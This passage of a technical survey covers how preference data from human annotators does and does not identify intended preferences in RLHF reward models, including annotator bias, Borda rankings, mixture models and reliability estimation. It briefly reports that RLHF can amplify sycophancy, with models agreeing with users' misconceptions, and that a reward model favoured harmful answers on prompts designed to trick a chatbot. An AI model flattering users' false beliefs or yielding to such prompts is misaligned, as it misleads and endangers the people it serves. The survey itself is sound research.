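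If the four annotators simply like long answers and the shortest response is the best, this assumption selects the wrong row. It treats the ranking produced by their length bias as the common ranking and the only unbiased annotator as the exception.

Compared with a single common ranking, the method reduced test error by 22% for judgements of people's ages, 37% for the quality of distorted versions of one image, and 12% for the appeal of universities. Some of the gain comes from modelling left and right clicks. In the image data, nine of the first ten annotators to receive personal rankings had clicked the same side every time, so their deviations don't reflect unusual taste. In the university data, only 7 of 340 annotators received personal rankings. Xu and colleagues explain that others also seemed to deviate but had made too few comparisons to establish this confidently.

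In the age data, the common ranking wrongly placed a 46-year-old above a 51-year-old. One annotator whose ranking differed greatly from the common one got this pair right. Another ranked the faces almost in reverse, and Xu and colleagues recommend removing that person. They could judge these two annotators because they knew the true ages, but a designer comparing essays has no true ranking to check against.

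Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, assumes that everyone differs somewhat from the average, instead of assuming sparse deviations. The method adjusts a shared reward model to each person's rating scale, with a slope for how widely they spread their scores and an offset for how generous they are. It then moves each estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the data are noisier. Suppose slopes vary around 1 with a variance of 0.25, and one person's slope is estimated at 2 with a sampling variance of 0.75. That estimate gets a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75), or a quarter, and moves to 1.25. On PRISM, the method reduced the typical error in predicted scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because a positive slope and an offset can't change the order of anyone's scores. For the same reason, the method can't remove a bias in the shared ranking.

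Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, also use one shared set of scores, but they multiply the gap between two responses' scores by each annotator's competence, which ranges from −1 to 1. Random clickers have a competence of 0, and annotators who reverse the shared ranking have negative values. In the five-person example, the four could have a competence of 1 and the fifth a competence of −1, which the paper calls "adversarial". But reversing the signs of all the scores and competences predicts the same choices and makes the four adversarial instead. Centring the scores and fixing their scale doesn't determine which group is adversarial, so the designer must also assume something like a competent majority. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that a single number for each annotator can't represent differences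 that depend on context, such as those of an annotator who might be reliable on code but careless on poetry.

### Whether agreement marks the intended preference

A majority-based method can work even if a few annotators ignore accuracy, but it fails if most people have the same bias. Ng and colleagues' method can remove a bias that affects nearly everyone, provided that some annotators lack it. These can be different annotators for different biases. However, the method requires every annotator to care about every intended factor.

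Agreement among annotators is most reliable when they all try to apply the same standard and their biases have separate causes. Suppose each annotator has an 80% chance of liking jargon, independently of the others. The chance that all of them like it is 11% with 10 annotators and about 0.1% with 30. Designers can also recruit for variety, such as by hiring some experts who find padding irritating. They don't need unbiased annotators, who would be much harder to find.

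But a larger panel is also more likely to include someone who ignores an intended factor. If 1% of annotators don't check accuracy, a panel of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one who doesn't. A practical method would therefore have to accept factors that nearly everyone uses, and the designer would have to decide how many exceptions to allow, which Theorem 2 doesn't determine.

Condorcet's jury theorem similarly justifies majority voting. If 101 annotators judge a pair independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a bias lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that further.

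Different annotators' biases often have a common cause. The website that selected the left button by default encouraged the same error in many people, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that annotators who share a user's misconception may prefer a response that agrees with it. Interface defaults are easy to vary between annotators, but widespread misconceptions aren't, so agreement between annotators is much weaker evidence against a shared misconception than against a bias caused by the interface.

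The annotators' role also matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgements, those who provide evidence about facts, and those who have authority as representatives of the public. According to Coyne, agreement among annotators suggests a real standard in the first two cases, but it is the wrong test when they represent a population, because members of that population may disagree with each other. For example, if half of users want a chatbot to joke about religion and half don't, neither half is mistaken.

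Agreement is most convincing when the annotators' task is to extend the designers' judgements, because they then have a common target. OpenAI, for example, screened annotators for its InstructGPT models partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. But much of the evidence that the annotators share the intended standard then comes from the researchers' own labels, so the screening can miss a bias that the researchers also have or that the questions don't test.

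Even on factual questions, a minority of annotators may know something the majority doesn't. Coyne points out that people in a particular situation are often the only ones who can anticipate how a decision will harm them. Suppose a response recommends a fast that is dangerous for people with diabetes, and only annotators with diabetes mark it down. Ng and colleagues' method would discard safety for diabetics as bias, because only some annotators use that factor, and a method that assumes few exceptions would treat those annotators as the exceptions.

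## Comparisons pooled without annotator identities

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice, so a designer can't compare one annotator with another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. In a dataset without annotator identities, the annotator's identity is hidden context, and so are the instructions if they differed between annotators.

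If the annotators represent a public that legitimately disagrees, there may be no shared preference to find. The designer might then define the intended preference as the ranking by *average utility*, where a response's utility is its score for one person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) justifies averaging on the grounds that comparisons determine each person's scores only up to a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking by average utility but does affect many other rules.

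Suppose one user scores two responses 0 and 2, and another scores them 5 and 4. A designer who wants to protect the least satisfied user compares each response's lowest score, 0 and 2, and picks the second response. Adding 10 to both of the first user's scores changes none of that user's choices, but the lowest scores become 5 and 4, so the designer picks the first response. The second response's average score is 0.5 higher in both cases. Averaging assumes that a one-point difference means the same for every user, which in these models amounts to assuming that every user's choices are equally noisy.

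### What standard training learns instead

A response's *Borda count* is its average chance of beating another response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count. At the best-fitting scores, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each response as it actually had. If the two numbers differed, changing that response's score would improve the fit. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the response with more wins must have the higher score.

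This ranking can differ from average utility even when the majority agrees with the average, as in an example from their proofs:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Wins against the others | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
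| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

Response A has by far the highest average, and most people prefer it to either alternative. Training still ranks B first because B beats C so often.

The ranking also depends on which responses the annotators see, as Pukdee and colleagues found for poorly fitting models in general. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types of user. One type scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average score. Training ranks it first if the third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled, but puts the first response on top if that share is 4%.

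To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for political groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option was sampled could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

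### When the learned order is correct

Borda count sometimes ranks responses in order of average utility. Each person's utility for a response is the average for that response plus a personal deviation. By Siththaranjan and colleagues' Theorem 3.2, the Borda order matches the average-utility order if the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The theorem also requires a mild technical condition, which the normal distribution satisfies.

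Suppose A's average is 1, B's is 0, and the deviations are normal with variance 1. A beats B 76% of the time. Against a third response with an average of 2, A wins 24% of the time and B wins 8%. A does at least as well as B against any third response, because A and B differ only in their averages. A therefore has the higher Borda count.

Real responses probably violate these conditions. A joke about religion divides people more than a spelling correction does, so the deviations have different distributions. The deviations are also unlikely to be independent, since someone who enjoys one long answer will tend to enjoy others. Even where the theorem applies, average utility includes any bias that doesn't cancel out across annotators.

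### Why no algorithm can always recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

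They suggest that 80% of users might have high incomes, but they don't put numbers on the gains and losses. Suppose the information costs each of those users 1 unit of utility and is worth 10 to each of the others. Its average utility is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2,

so the chatbot should provide it. If it is worth only 1 to the others, the average is −0.6, and the chatbot should leave it out. But if people always choose what they prefer, 20% of choices favour the information in both cases. The comparisons are identical.

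Theorem 3.4 shows that any algorithm that learns a ranking from such comparisons misranks the average utilities of some population, even with unlimited data. The proof uses two responses and two populations. In one population, half the people gain 3 in utility from the second response relative to the first and half lose 1, so the average is +1. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average is −1. Each response wins half the time in both populations, so the algorithm has to return the same ranking for both and is wrong about at least one.

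Noise can reveal the strength of one person's preference, but Shirali and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons from at least two types of user do not identify the average-utility ranking under any continuous model of choice. If each student follows the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose the information 41.5% of the time when the minority gains 10 and 36.1% when it gains 1, so these two cases are distinguishable. But a population in which everyone loses 0.34 would also choose the information 41.5% of the time, although its average utility is negative rather than positive.

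*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility can be lost. In its model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with each utility gap multiplied by β. At β = 5, someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the best 99.3% of the time. At this β, if each user makes one comparison, any method has some population in which it achieves at most 39% of the best possible average utility. For large β, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this general limit. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in comparisons on average, matches the limit. Extra comparisons from each user don't raise the limit for either method, since both pool the choices and ignore who made them. Ordinary populations may lose much less than these worst cases.

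### Detecting disagreement

A designer who can't recover the average may still want to know where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model outputs a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the utilities of response A are normally distributed with mean μ(A) and standard deviation s(A), and

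P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. They summarise a dataset by its explained variance, which is the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average of s². A value near 1 suggests that the text accounts for nearly all the variation in utility, and a low value suggests hidden context.

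They tested this on the two parts of HH-RLHF, separately and mixed. Explained variance was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on the mixture. A second version, which spreads probability over ten fixed utility values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. Explained variance was lowest on the mixture in both versions, but its level depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

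The mixture was also partly artificial. Prompts in HH-RLHF normally reveal the objective, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective.

On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their estimated utility distributions, in the ten-value version, reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

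These experiments date from 2023 and used a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. Later work has raised a more basic doubt about whether comparisons can determine the spread of utilities at all.

### Why the spread is not identified

Suppose one response beats another 69% of the time. People might value it more by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, or by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, since Φ(1/2) = Φ(2/4). Bradley–Terry scores have the same ambiguity of scale when the noise level is unknown. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that the normal model always has this ambiguity, and that, as usual, a constant can be added to every mean without changing the comparison probabilities.

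Neither ambiguity affects explained variance, which is a ratio of variances, but other ambiguities do. For example, some people may rate everything higher. Including their generosity in the model increases the spread of every response's utility and lowers explained variance, but it doesn't affect any comparison because it adds the same amount to both responses' utilities.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) lets a person's utilities for different responses be correlated. It shows that with three or more responses, infinitely many patterns of correlation and spread produce the same pairwise choices, even after ruling out differences that come only from rescaling all the utilities or adding a common amount to them. In the simplest case, all responses have the same average utility, so every pair splits evenly however much people disagree. Distributional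 preference learning returns a definite spread partly because it assumes that the utilities are independent.

### Two anchor labels

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity in their model with two *anchor labels* for each response. These record whether its utility reaches a low threshold τ₁ and whether it reaches a higher one, τ₂. A designer could ask people whether an answer is acceptable and whether it is good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares who say yes, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals those shares. Then

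s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s × z₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that 84% of people call acceptable and 50% call good has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and μ = 1. An answer that only 69% call acceptable and 50% call good has z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and μ is again 1. People value the two answers equally on average but disagree twice as much about the second.

Anchors would help in the college example too. With thresholds at 0 and 5, 20% of users would place the grant information above 0 whether it was worth 1 or 10 to them, but they would place it above 5 only if it was worth 10. The formulas would still fail, because a normal distribution can't describe a population with 80% at −1 and 20% at 10. The method also assumes that everyone means the same thing by "good".

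Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with several judgements per comparison. With a 3-billion-parameter model and the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, 73.2% for the normal model without anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored version that scored 80.4% on RewardBench got 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

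These gains are weak evidence about identification. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, so they brought in outside judgements of quality that the ordinary models never received. Each response also got only one score, which the researchers compared with the two thresholds, and one judge's score can't show how much people disagree about a response. A fair test would need anchor labels from many people.

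### Response times

Response times can also be added to the data without asking extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. A larger gap in utility between the options makes the evidence accumulate faster. Without response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

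In the college example, if the boundary is set so that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, students who gain 1 take on average 4.6 times as long to decide as those who gain 10. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and decision times together identify the average gap, even if each anonymous person chooses only once. They assume everyone has the same boundary, but the designer needn't know it.

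Their method worked on simulated data and on choices between sums of money paid at different dates. Comparisons of two long answers are harder because much of the response time is spent reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for such delays and for unequal boundaries, but standard datasets don't yet include response times.

### What annotator information adds

Shirali and colleagues ask how much a designer gains from knowing something about who made each choice. They start with the least informative case, in which the dataset links pairs of choices made by the same unnamed person. These links are enough to estimate how much the gap between two responses varies across people, which the usual methods can't estimate from anonymous data.

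The variance allows an approximate correction. Suppose half of users gain nothing from a response and half gain 2, so the average is 1 and the variance is 1. They choose it 69% of the time. A standard reward model would infer a gap of 0.80, because it ignores the variation. Shirali and colleagues instead use

P(chosen) ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × variance,

where m is the average gap and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. With the variance set to 1, this gives a gap of about 1.03. The approximation gets worse as people differ more. Repeated judgements of the same pair can do better: Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that they can recover the exact order, and that the number needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility.

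At the other extreme, one user of each type judges every pair. If the types are equally common, the designer can recover average utility from the unanimous verdicts alone. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a unanimous vote favors a response are the product of the individual users' odds of favoring it. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the users' utility gaps between the two responses, and dividing by the number of types gives the average gap.

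Relying on unanimous panels can require a great deal of data. Suppose the college chatbot has five equally common types of user, four of which lose 1 from the information while the fifth gains 10. Among unanimous panels, the log-odds in favour of the information are −4 + 10 = 6, and dividing by five gives the correct average, 1.2. But only about one panel in 190 is unanimous, so the developer would need about 950 individual judgements for each usable verdict.

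Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no loss function that trains the language model directly on the panels' choices can use the panels that disagree and still guarantee the best policy given unlimited data. A designer who wants to use the disagreements must therefore accept an approximation or give up direct training.

They tested the unanimity method on HH-RLHF prompts and responses with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model agreed with average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous choices. However, they redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, and they didn't count the discarded choices, which real annotators would also have to be paid for.

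Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids this waste, because every judgement contributes to some model. The designer must train and store all the models, and must either know each annotator's type or infer it from their choices.

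## Annotators who fall into a few types

Before training a separate reward model for each type of annotator, a designer has to find the types. If nobody recorded them, the designer can assume that there are only a few, such as people who like long answers and people who like short ones, and try to infer each type's scores from everyone's choices together. With two types, the probability of choosing response A over B is

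p × σ(a(A) − a(B)) + (1 − p) × σ(b(A) − b(B)),

where p is the share of comparisons that the first type makes, a and b are the two types' scores, and σ converts a score gap into a Bradley–Terry probability. Statisticians call this a *mixture* of Bradley–Terry models.

### How many responses it takes

With n responses to a prompt, each type has n − 1 unknown score gaps, and the share p is also unknown, so there are 2n − 1 unknowns in total. Unlimited comparisons give one probability, and so one equation, for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

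| Responses | Unknowns | Equations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 |

With two types, the data can't determine all the unknowns if there are four responses or fewer. Five responses give enough equations, though some of these might follow from the others. With three types there are 3n − 1 unknowns, so the designer needs at least seven responses.

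*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which pairwise comparisons of four responses can't distinguish two populations of annotators. In the first population, half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. In both populations, A and B always beat C and D, and annotators split evenly between A and B and between C and D, so the comparisons don't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

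For five or more responses, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that two types are *generically identified*. If annotators compare every pair, the data determine p and both sets of scores for all values except a set of measure zero. (A line drawn on a square has measure zero in the same sense, because a point chosen at random has no chance of landing exactly on it.)

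Zhang and colleagues' proof turns the equations into polynomials. The number of solutions to a system of polynomial equations is usually the same for almost all values of its coefficients. For example, x² = t has two complex solutions for every t except 0. So they only had to count the solutions for one suitable set of values. They set p = 0.3 and gave five responses strengths, meaning exp(score), of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one type and 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2 for the other. Algebra software found exactly two solutions, the true one and the same one with the types swapped. Each further response adds equations that reduce to linear ones in its two unknown strengths.

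This doesn't contradict Shirali and colleagues' proof that pooled comparisons fail to identify average utility. Identification fails if even one pair of populations with different average utilities produces the same data, whereas generic identification allows for such exceptions.

### The exceptions

Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, had already constructed such an exception for any number of responses. The two types disagree about one response and find all the others equally good. For instance, one of five answers might open with a joke, and half of annotators might choose it over any other answer 90% of the time, while the other half choose it 30% of the time. It wins 60% of its comparisons, and every other pair splits evenly. The results would be the same if the two halves chose it 80% and 40% of the time, or if everyone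 chose it 60% of the time, so the designer can't tell whether people disagree about the joke, or by how much.

Real responses are unlikely to tie exactly, but near-ties cause trouble too, because generic identification doesn't limit how much data a designer needs. Suppose one of the other answers scores 0.1 lower than the rest for everyone. The joke beats it 61.5% of the time under the 90/30 explanation and 62.0% under the 80/40 one. The designer would need about 40,000 comparisons of that pair for the difference to be twice its standard error, and adjusting the other scores might shrink the difference further.

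Much less is known about three or more types. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only two, and Fang and colleagues write in their survey of the Bradley–Terry model that many gaps remain. There are certainly more exceptions, since *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) shows that three equally common types can be impossible to identify even if annotators report the exact gap between two scores. Suppose each third of annotators scores a different one of three responses 1 point above the other two, which they score equally. In another population, each third scores a different response 1 point below the other two, which they also score equally. For every pair, a third of annotators in either population report a gap of 1, a third 0 and a third −1.

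Even a unique solution can be hard to find, because the likelihood of a mixture model can have several peaks and the fitting software may stop at the wrong one. In simulations from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), the fitting method recovered the true parameters in most settings, but it failed when there were many types with highly correlated scores and when noise dominated the choices. The failure with correlated scores is a concern for a designer trying to find biased annotators, since types that share an intended preference and differ only in their biases will have correlated scores.

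### Prompts with only two responses

If each prompt has two responses, every prompt adds two unknown gaps, one for each type, but only one equation. With 1,000 such prompts, there are 2,001 unknowns and 1,000 equations. With five responses per prompt, there would be 8,001 unknowns and 10,000 equations.

A reward model can reduce the number of unknowns by using the same function to score every response. For example, if each type's score is a weighted sum of five measured features, two types have only 11 unknowns, however many prompts there are. Two responses per prompt might then be enough, but the answer depends on the assumed function being right.

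Analysing prompts separately causes another problem when the types are equally common. The designer may find two sets of scores for a medical question and two for a poem, without knowing which sets come from the same type of annotator. If the split is 70/30 for both prompts, the designer can match the sets by group size.

### Three judgements from each annotator

The designer can learn much more if the dataset records which judgements came from the same person, even under a random code. Suppose each annotator judges the same three pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. Pooling the choices across annotators gives three percentages, one for each pair, while keeping each annotator's choices together gives the frequencies of eight patterns, from three longer choices to three shorter ones. These frequencies must sum to 100%, so they give seven equations. A model with two types of annotator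 also has seven unknowns, namely p and each type's chance of choosing the longer response in each pair.

The table compares two explanations. To keep the arithmetic simple, each type has the same chance of choosing the longer response in every pair.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sizes of the two types | 50% and 50% | 80% and 20% |
| Chance of choosing the longer response | 90% and 30% | 75% and 0% |
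| One given choice is the longer response | 60% | 60% |
| Two given choices both are | 45% | 45% |
| All three choices are | 37.8% | 33.75% |

Two judgements from each annotator can't distinguish the explanations, but three can. If the first one is true, the designer can recover its numbers as follows. Call a type's chance of choosing the longer response x. For some c and d, both types' values of x solve the equation x² = cx + d, and therefore also x³ = cx² + dx. The averages of x, x² and x³ over annotators are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.378, so

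0.45 = 0.6c + d and 0.378 = 0.45c + 0.6d.

This gives c = 1.2 and d = −0.27, and the equation x² = 1.2x − 0.27 has the solutions 0.9 and 0.3. The types must be equally common, because the average is 0.6.

Joseph Kruskal proved the general theorem in 1977, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, extended it to many other models. For each of three judgements, make a table with one row per type that lists the probabilities of that type's possible answers. The table's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent. The three judgements identify k types, apart from the order in which we list them, if

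I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2k + 2.

For two types, the ranks must sum to 6. A yes-or-no judgement has rank 2 if the types have different chances of saying yes and rank 1 if they have the same chance, so the types must differ on all three pairs.

To handle more types, Allman and colleagues combine several judgements into one with more possible answers. Five yes-or-no judgements generically identify up to four types, and seven identify up to eight. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee identification. Three types and four judgements give 15 equations for 14 unknowns, but infinitely many solutions remain, as shown by an example from Leo Goodman that Allman and colleagues cite. They also assume that the designer knows the number of types.

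The three pairs can come from unrelated prompts with two responses each, so linking judgements by annotator avoids the shortage of equations in the pooled data. Once the designer knows how the two types behave on one pair where they differ, adding another pair takes only two judgements per annotator. Each annotator judges the known pair and the new one, and the frequencies of the joint answers give two linear equations for the two unknowns, which are each type's chance of preferring a given response in the new pair.

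### Rankings as linked judgements

A ranking also links several judgements by the same person. The usual model for rankings, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry by assuming that a person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved that complete rankings of 2k − 1 responses or fewer do not always identify k types. Zhao and Xia later proved that rankings of four responses identify two types without the exceptions that affect pairs. For more types, Zhao, Piech and Xia proved, for instance, that rankings of eight responses generically identify up to six.

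Li and colleagues tested this with simulated types. They trained a small language model on rankings and measured how often it assigned each ranking to the right type. With pairs alone, it did no better than random guessing for three or four types, and longer rankings solved the problem. But this is a harsh test of pairs, because the outcome of one comparison can point to at most two types. With four equally common types, even someone who knew all the scores would be right at most half the time.

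Annotators rarely rank many responses, so Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings by having a language model write extra responses and placing them all below the ones that annotators ranked. When they checked this on one dataset, over 81% of the extra responses scored lower than the existing ones. Their proof that the method identifies the types also assumes that the extra responses have distinct scores. On two feedback datasets, the full method improved the accuracy of assigning rankings to types by an average of 43.7% over simpler models. But the added rankings are guesses about what annotators would have said, so the method would misrepresent a type that liked some of the new responses.

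### Independence within a type

Kruskal's theorem depends on *conditional independence*, which means that among annotators of the same type, the answer to one pair carries no information about the answer to another. This condition can fail when annotators get tired or tend to repeat earlier answers.

Suppose all annotators have the same tastes and choose the longer response 60% of the time. Each session has three pairs, but in three eighths of sessions the annotator reads only the first pair and repeats that answer for the other two. Annotators then choose the longer response in both of any two given pairs in 45% of sessions, and in all three pairs in 36%. A two-type model fits these data perfectly, with 66% of annotators choosing the longer response 82% of the time and the other 34% choosing it 18% of the time, even though neither type exists.

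A fourth judgement in each session would show that the two-type model is wrong. Annotators would choose the longer response all four times in 30.6% of sessions, while the model predicts 29.3%. But if the designer then added a third type, the model would fit perfectly again. Its three types would be annotators who always choose the longer response, annotators who always choose the shorter one, and annotators who choose the longer one 60% of the time.

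### Which type is biased

Swapping the two types never changes the data, so the equations always have at least two solutions. Statisticians call this *label switching*. It is harmless if the designer only wants to predict choices or average over the types, but not if the designer wants to keep one type's preferences and discard the other's.

For example, the data might show that 70% of annotators reward length and 30% penalise it. Padding might impress the majority, or the minority might skip anything long. Both types might also like confident wording more than the designer intends, and then neither has the intended preference. The mixture model describes what each type chooses and how common each type is, but the designer needs other information to decide which type, if any, to trust.

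Reliability models try to settle this by assuming that each question has a right answer and estimating how often each annotator gives it. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic version in 1979, for clinicians who assess the same patients when nobody knows the patients' true condition. The equations are the same as for annotator types, but the hidden type is now which response in the pair is better, and the three judgements come from three annotators.

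Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever response is better, and make their errors independently. The first two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. The first and third agree on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. To work backwards, let d be twice an annotator's accuracy minus 1. For any two annotators, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their values of d, so

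d₁d₂ = 0.48, d₁d₃ = 0.32 and d₂d₃ = 0.24.

So d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and d₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The positive value gives the true accuracies. The negative value gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, with the opposite response counted as better in every pair. Both solutions predict the same verdicts.

If the designer assumes that annotators are right more often than chance, only the first solution remains. Knowing this about one annotator is enough, because the products then determine the signs of the others.

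Reward models can also include annotator reliability. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models with a "rationality" parameter β for each annotator, which works like competence in Shejole and colleagues' model. If β can be negative, the same ambiguity of sign remains. Requiring β to be positive removes the ambiguity, but it also assumes that no annotator reverses the ranking.

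Reliability models, like other methods that rely on agreement, fail when annotators share a bias. If all three annotators prefer longer responses, the model will assign them high reliability scores, which will reflect how consistently they pick the longer response.

### Hot and iced coffee

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) tried to separate two simulated annotators without recording who made each choice. One likes iced coffee and makes 40% of the comparisons, and the other likes hot coffee and makes 60%. Each comparison offers coffee at two random temperatures.

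In a simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, one annotator likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. A model with two annotators recovered both preferences, because two people with one favourite each choose differently from one person with two favourites. Offered iced or lukewarm coffee, the pair would choose iced 40% of the time, since the one who likes hot coffee would take the lukewarm cup. A single person who liked iced and hot coffee as much as the pair's combined preferences imply would choose iced 98% of the time.

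The example has two other advantages. Every comparison concerns the same temperature scale, which has far more than five options to compare, and the researchers set the number of annotators in the model to two. They call the need to know this number in advance an important drawback.

They then tried a harder case with text. One simulated annotator preferred sentences like those of a language model trained on short sentences, and the other preferred sentences like those of a model trained on long ones. From 32,768 comparisons, a model that assumed a single annotator learned to write medium-length sentences much more often than either the short-sentence or the long-sentence model did. The two-annotator method that had worked for coffee failed to separate these preferences. There were far more possible sentences than comparisons, so the preferences may still have been identifiable even though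 the method couldn't find them with the data it had.

### A claim that more data never helps

*Position*, a 2026 paper on aligning models with diverse users, argues that pooled comparisons don't identify the sizes and preferences of conflicting subgroups, "regardless of sample size". This is too strong for two Bradley–Terry types in general, because Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers types that disagree, as long as annotators compare every pair among at least five responses and the scores lie outside the exceptional set.

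The claim is correct when the two types have exactly opposite scores. If the types are equally common, every pair splits evenly however strongly people feel, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example of their own. If they are not, the comparisons reveal something about the scores but still don't identify the types. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A to B by 1 and 40% prefer B to A by 1. They choose A

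0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 54.6%

of the time. If 80% of annotators clicked at random and 20% preferred A by 1, they would choose A

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.731 = 54.6%

of the time as well. The two calculations agree for any score gap, so no number of responses would separate a population with a large dissenting minority from one with few attentive annotators.

The experiments in *Position* use two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. When the conflict was strong, a single reward model gave nearly zero weight to every attribute. Its predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points for the pooled choice probabilities (mean squared error 0.008) and about 25 points for those within each subgroup (0.06 to 0.07). In another test, the ratio of subgroup error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups became more different.

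These are good reasons not to trust a low pooled error, but they don't test the claim about identification. The model had only one set of weights, so it would have been wrong about the subgroups even if the data had identified them. A proper test would fit a two-type model from many starting points and check whether very different solutions predict the pooled choices equally well.

*Position* also recommends that researchers report how much their conclusions depend on prior assumptions about the mixture. In the 60/40 example, a designer who assumes that few annotators click at random will find a large minority with opposite preferences, while one who assumes that many do will find hardly any dissent.

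## Tastes that vary continuously, and why a third option helps

Annotators may not fall into a few types. One might like formal wording a little, another a lot, and a third might find it slightly irritating. Economists often describe such a population with the *random coefficients logit*, which two studies applied to the American car market in 1980. Each response has known features, such as accuracy and length, and each annotator weighs them by a personal vector b, with one number per feature. Let d be the features of response A minus those of response B, and let b·d be the sum of these differences, each multiplied by its weight. The annotator then chooses A with probability σ(b·d), as in Bradley–Terry. For example, an annotator who weighs accuracy at 2 and length at −1 has a σ(2 − 1) ≈ 73% chance of choosing a response that is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other.

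A distribution f describes how common each b is. The pooled probability of choosing A is the average of σ(b·d) over f, and the designer wants to recover f from these averages. A population with a few types is the special case in which f puts all its weight on a few values of b.

### Opposite tastes cancel
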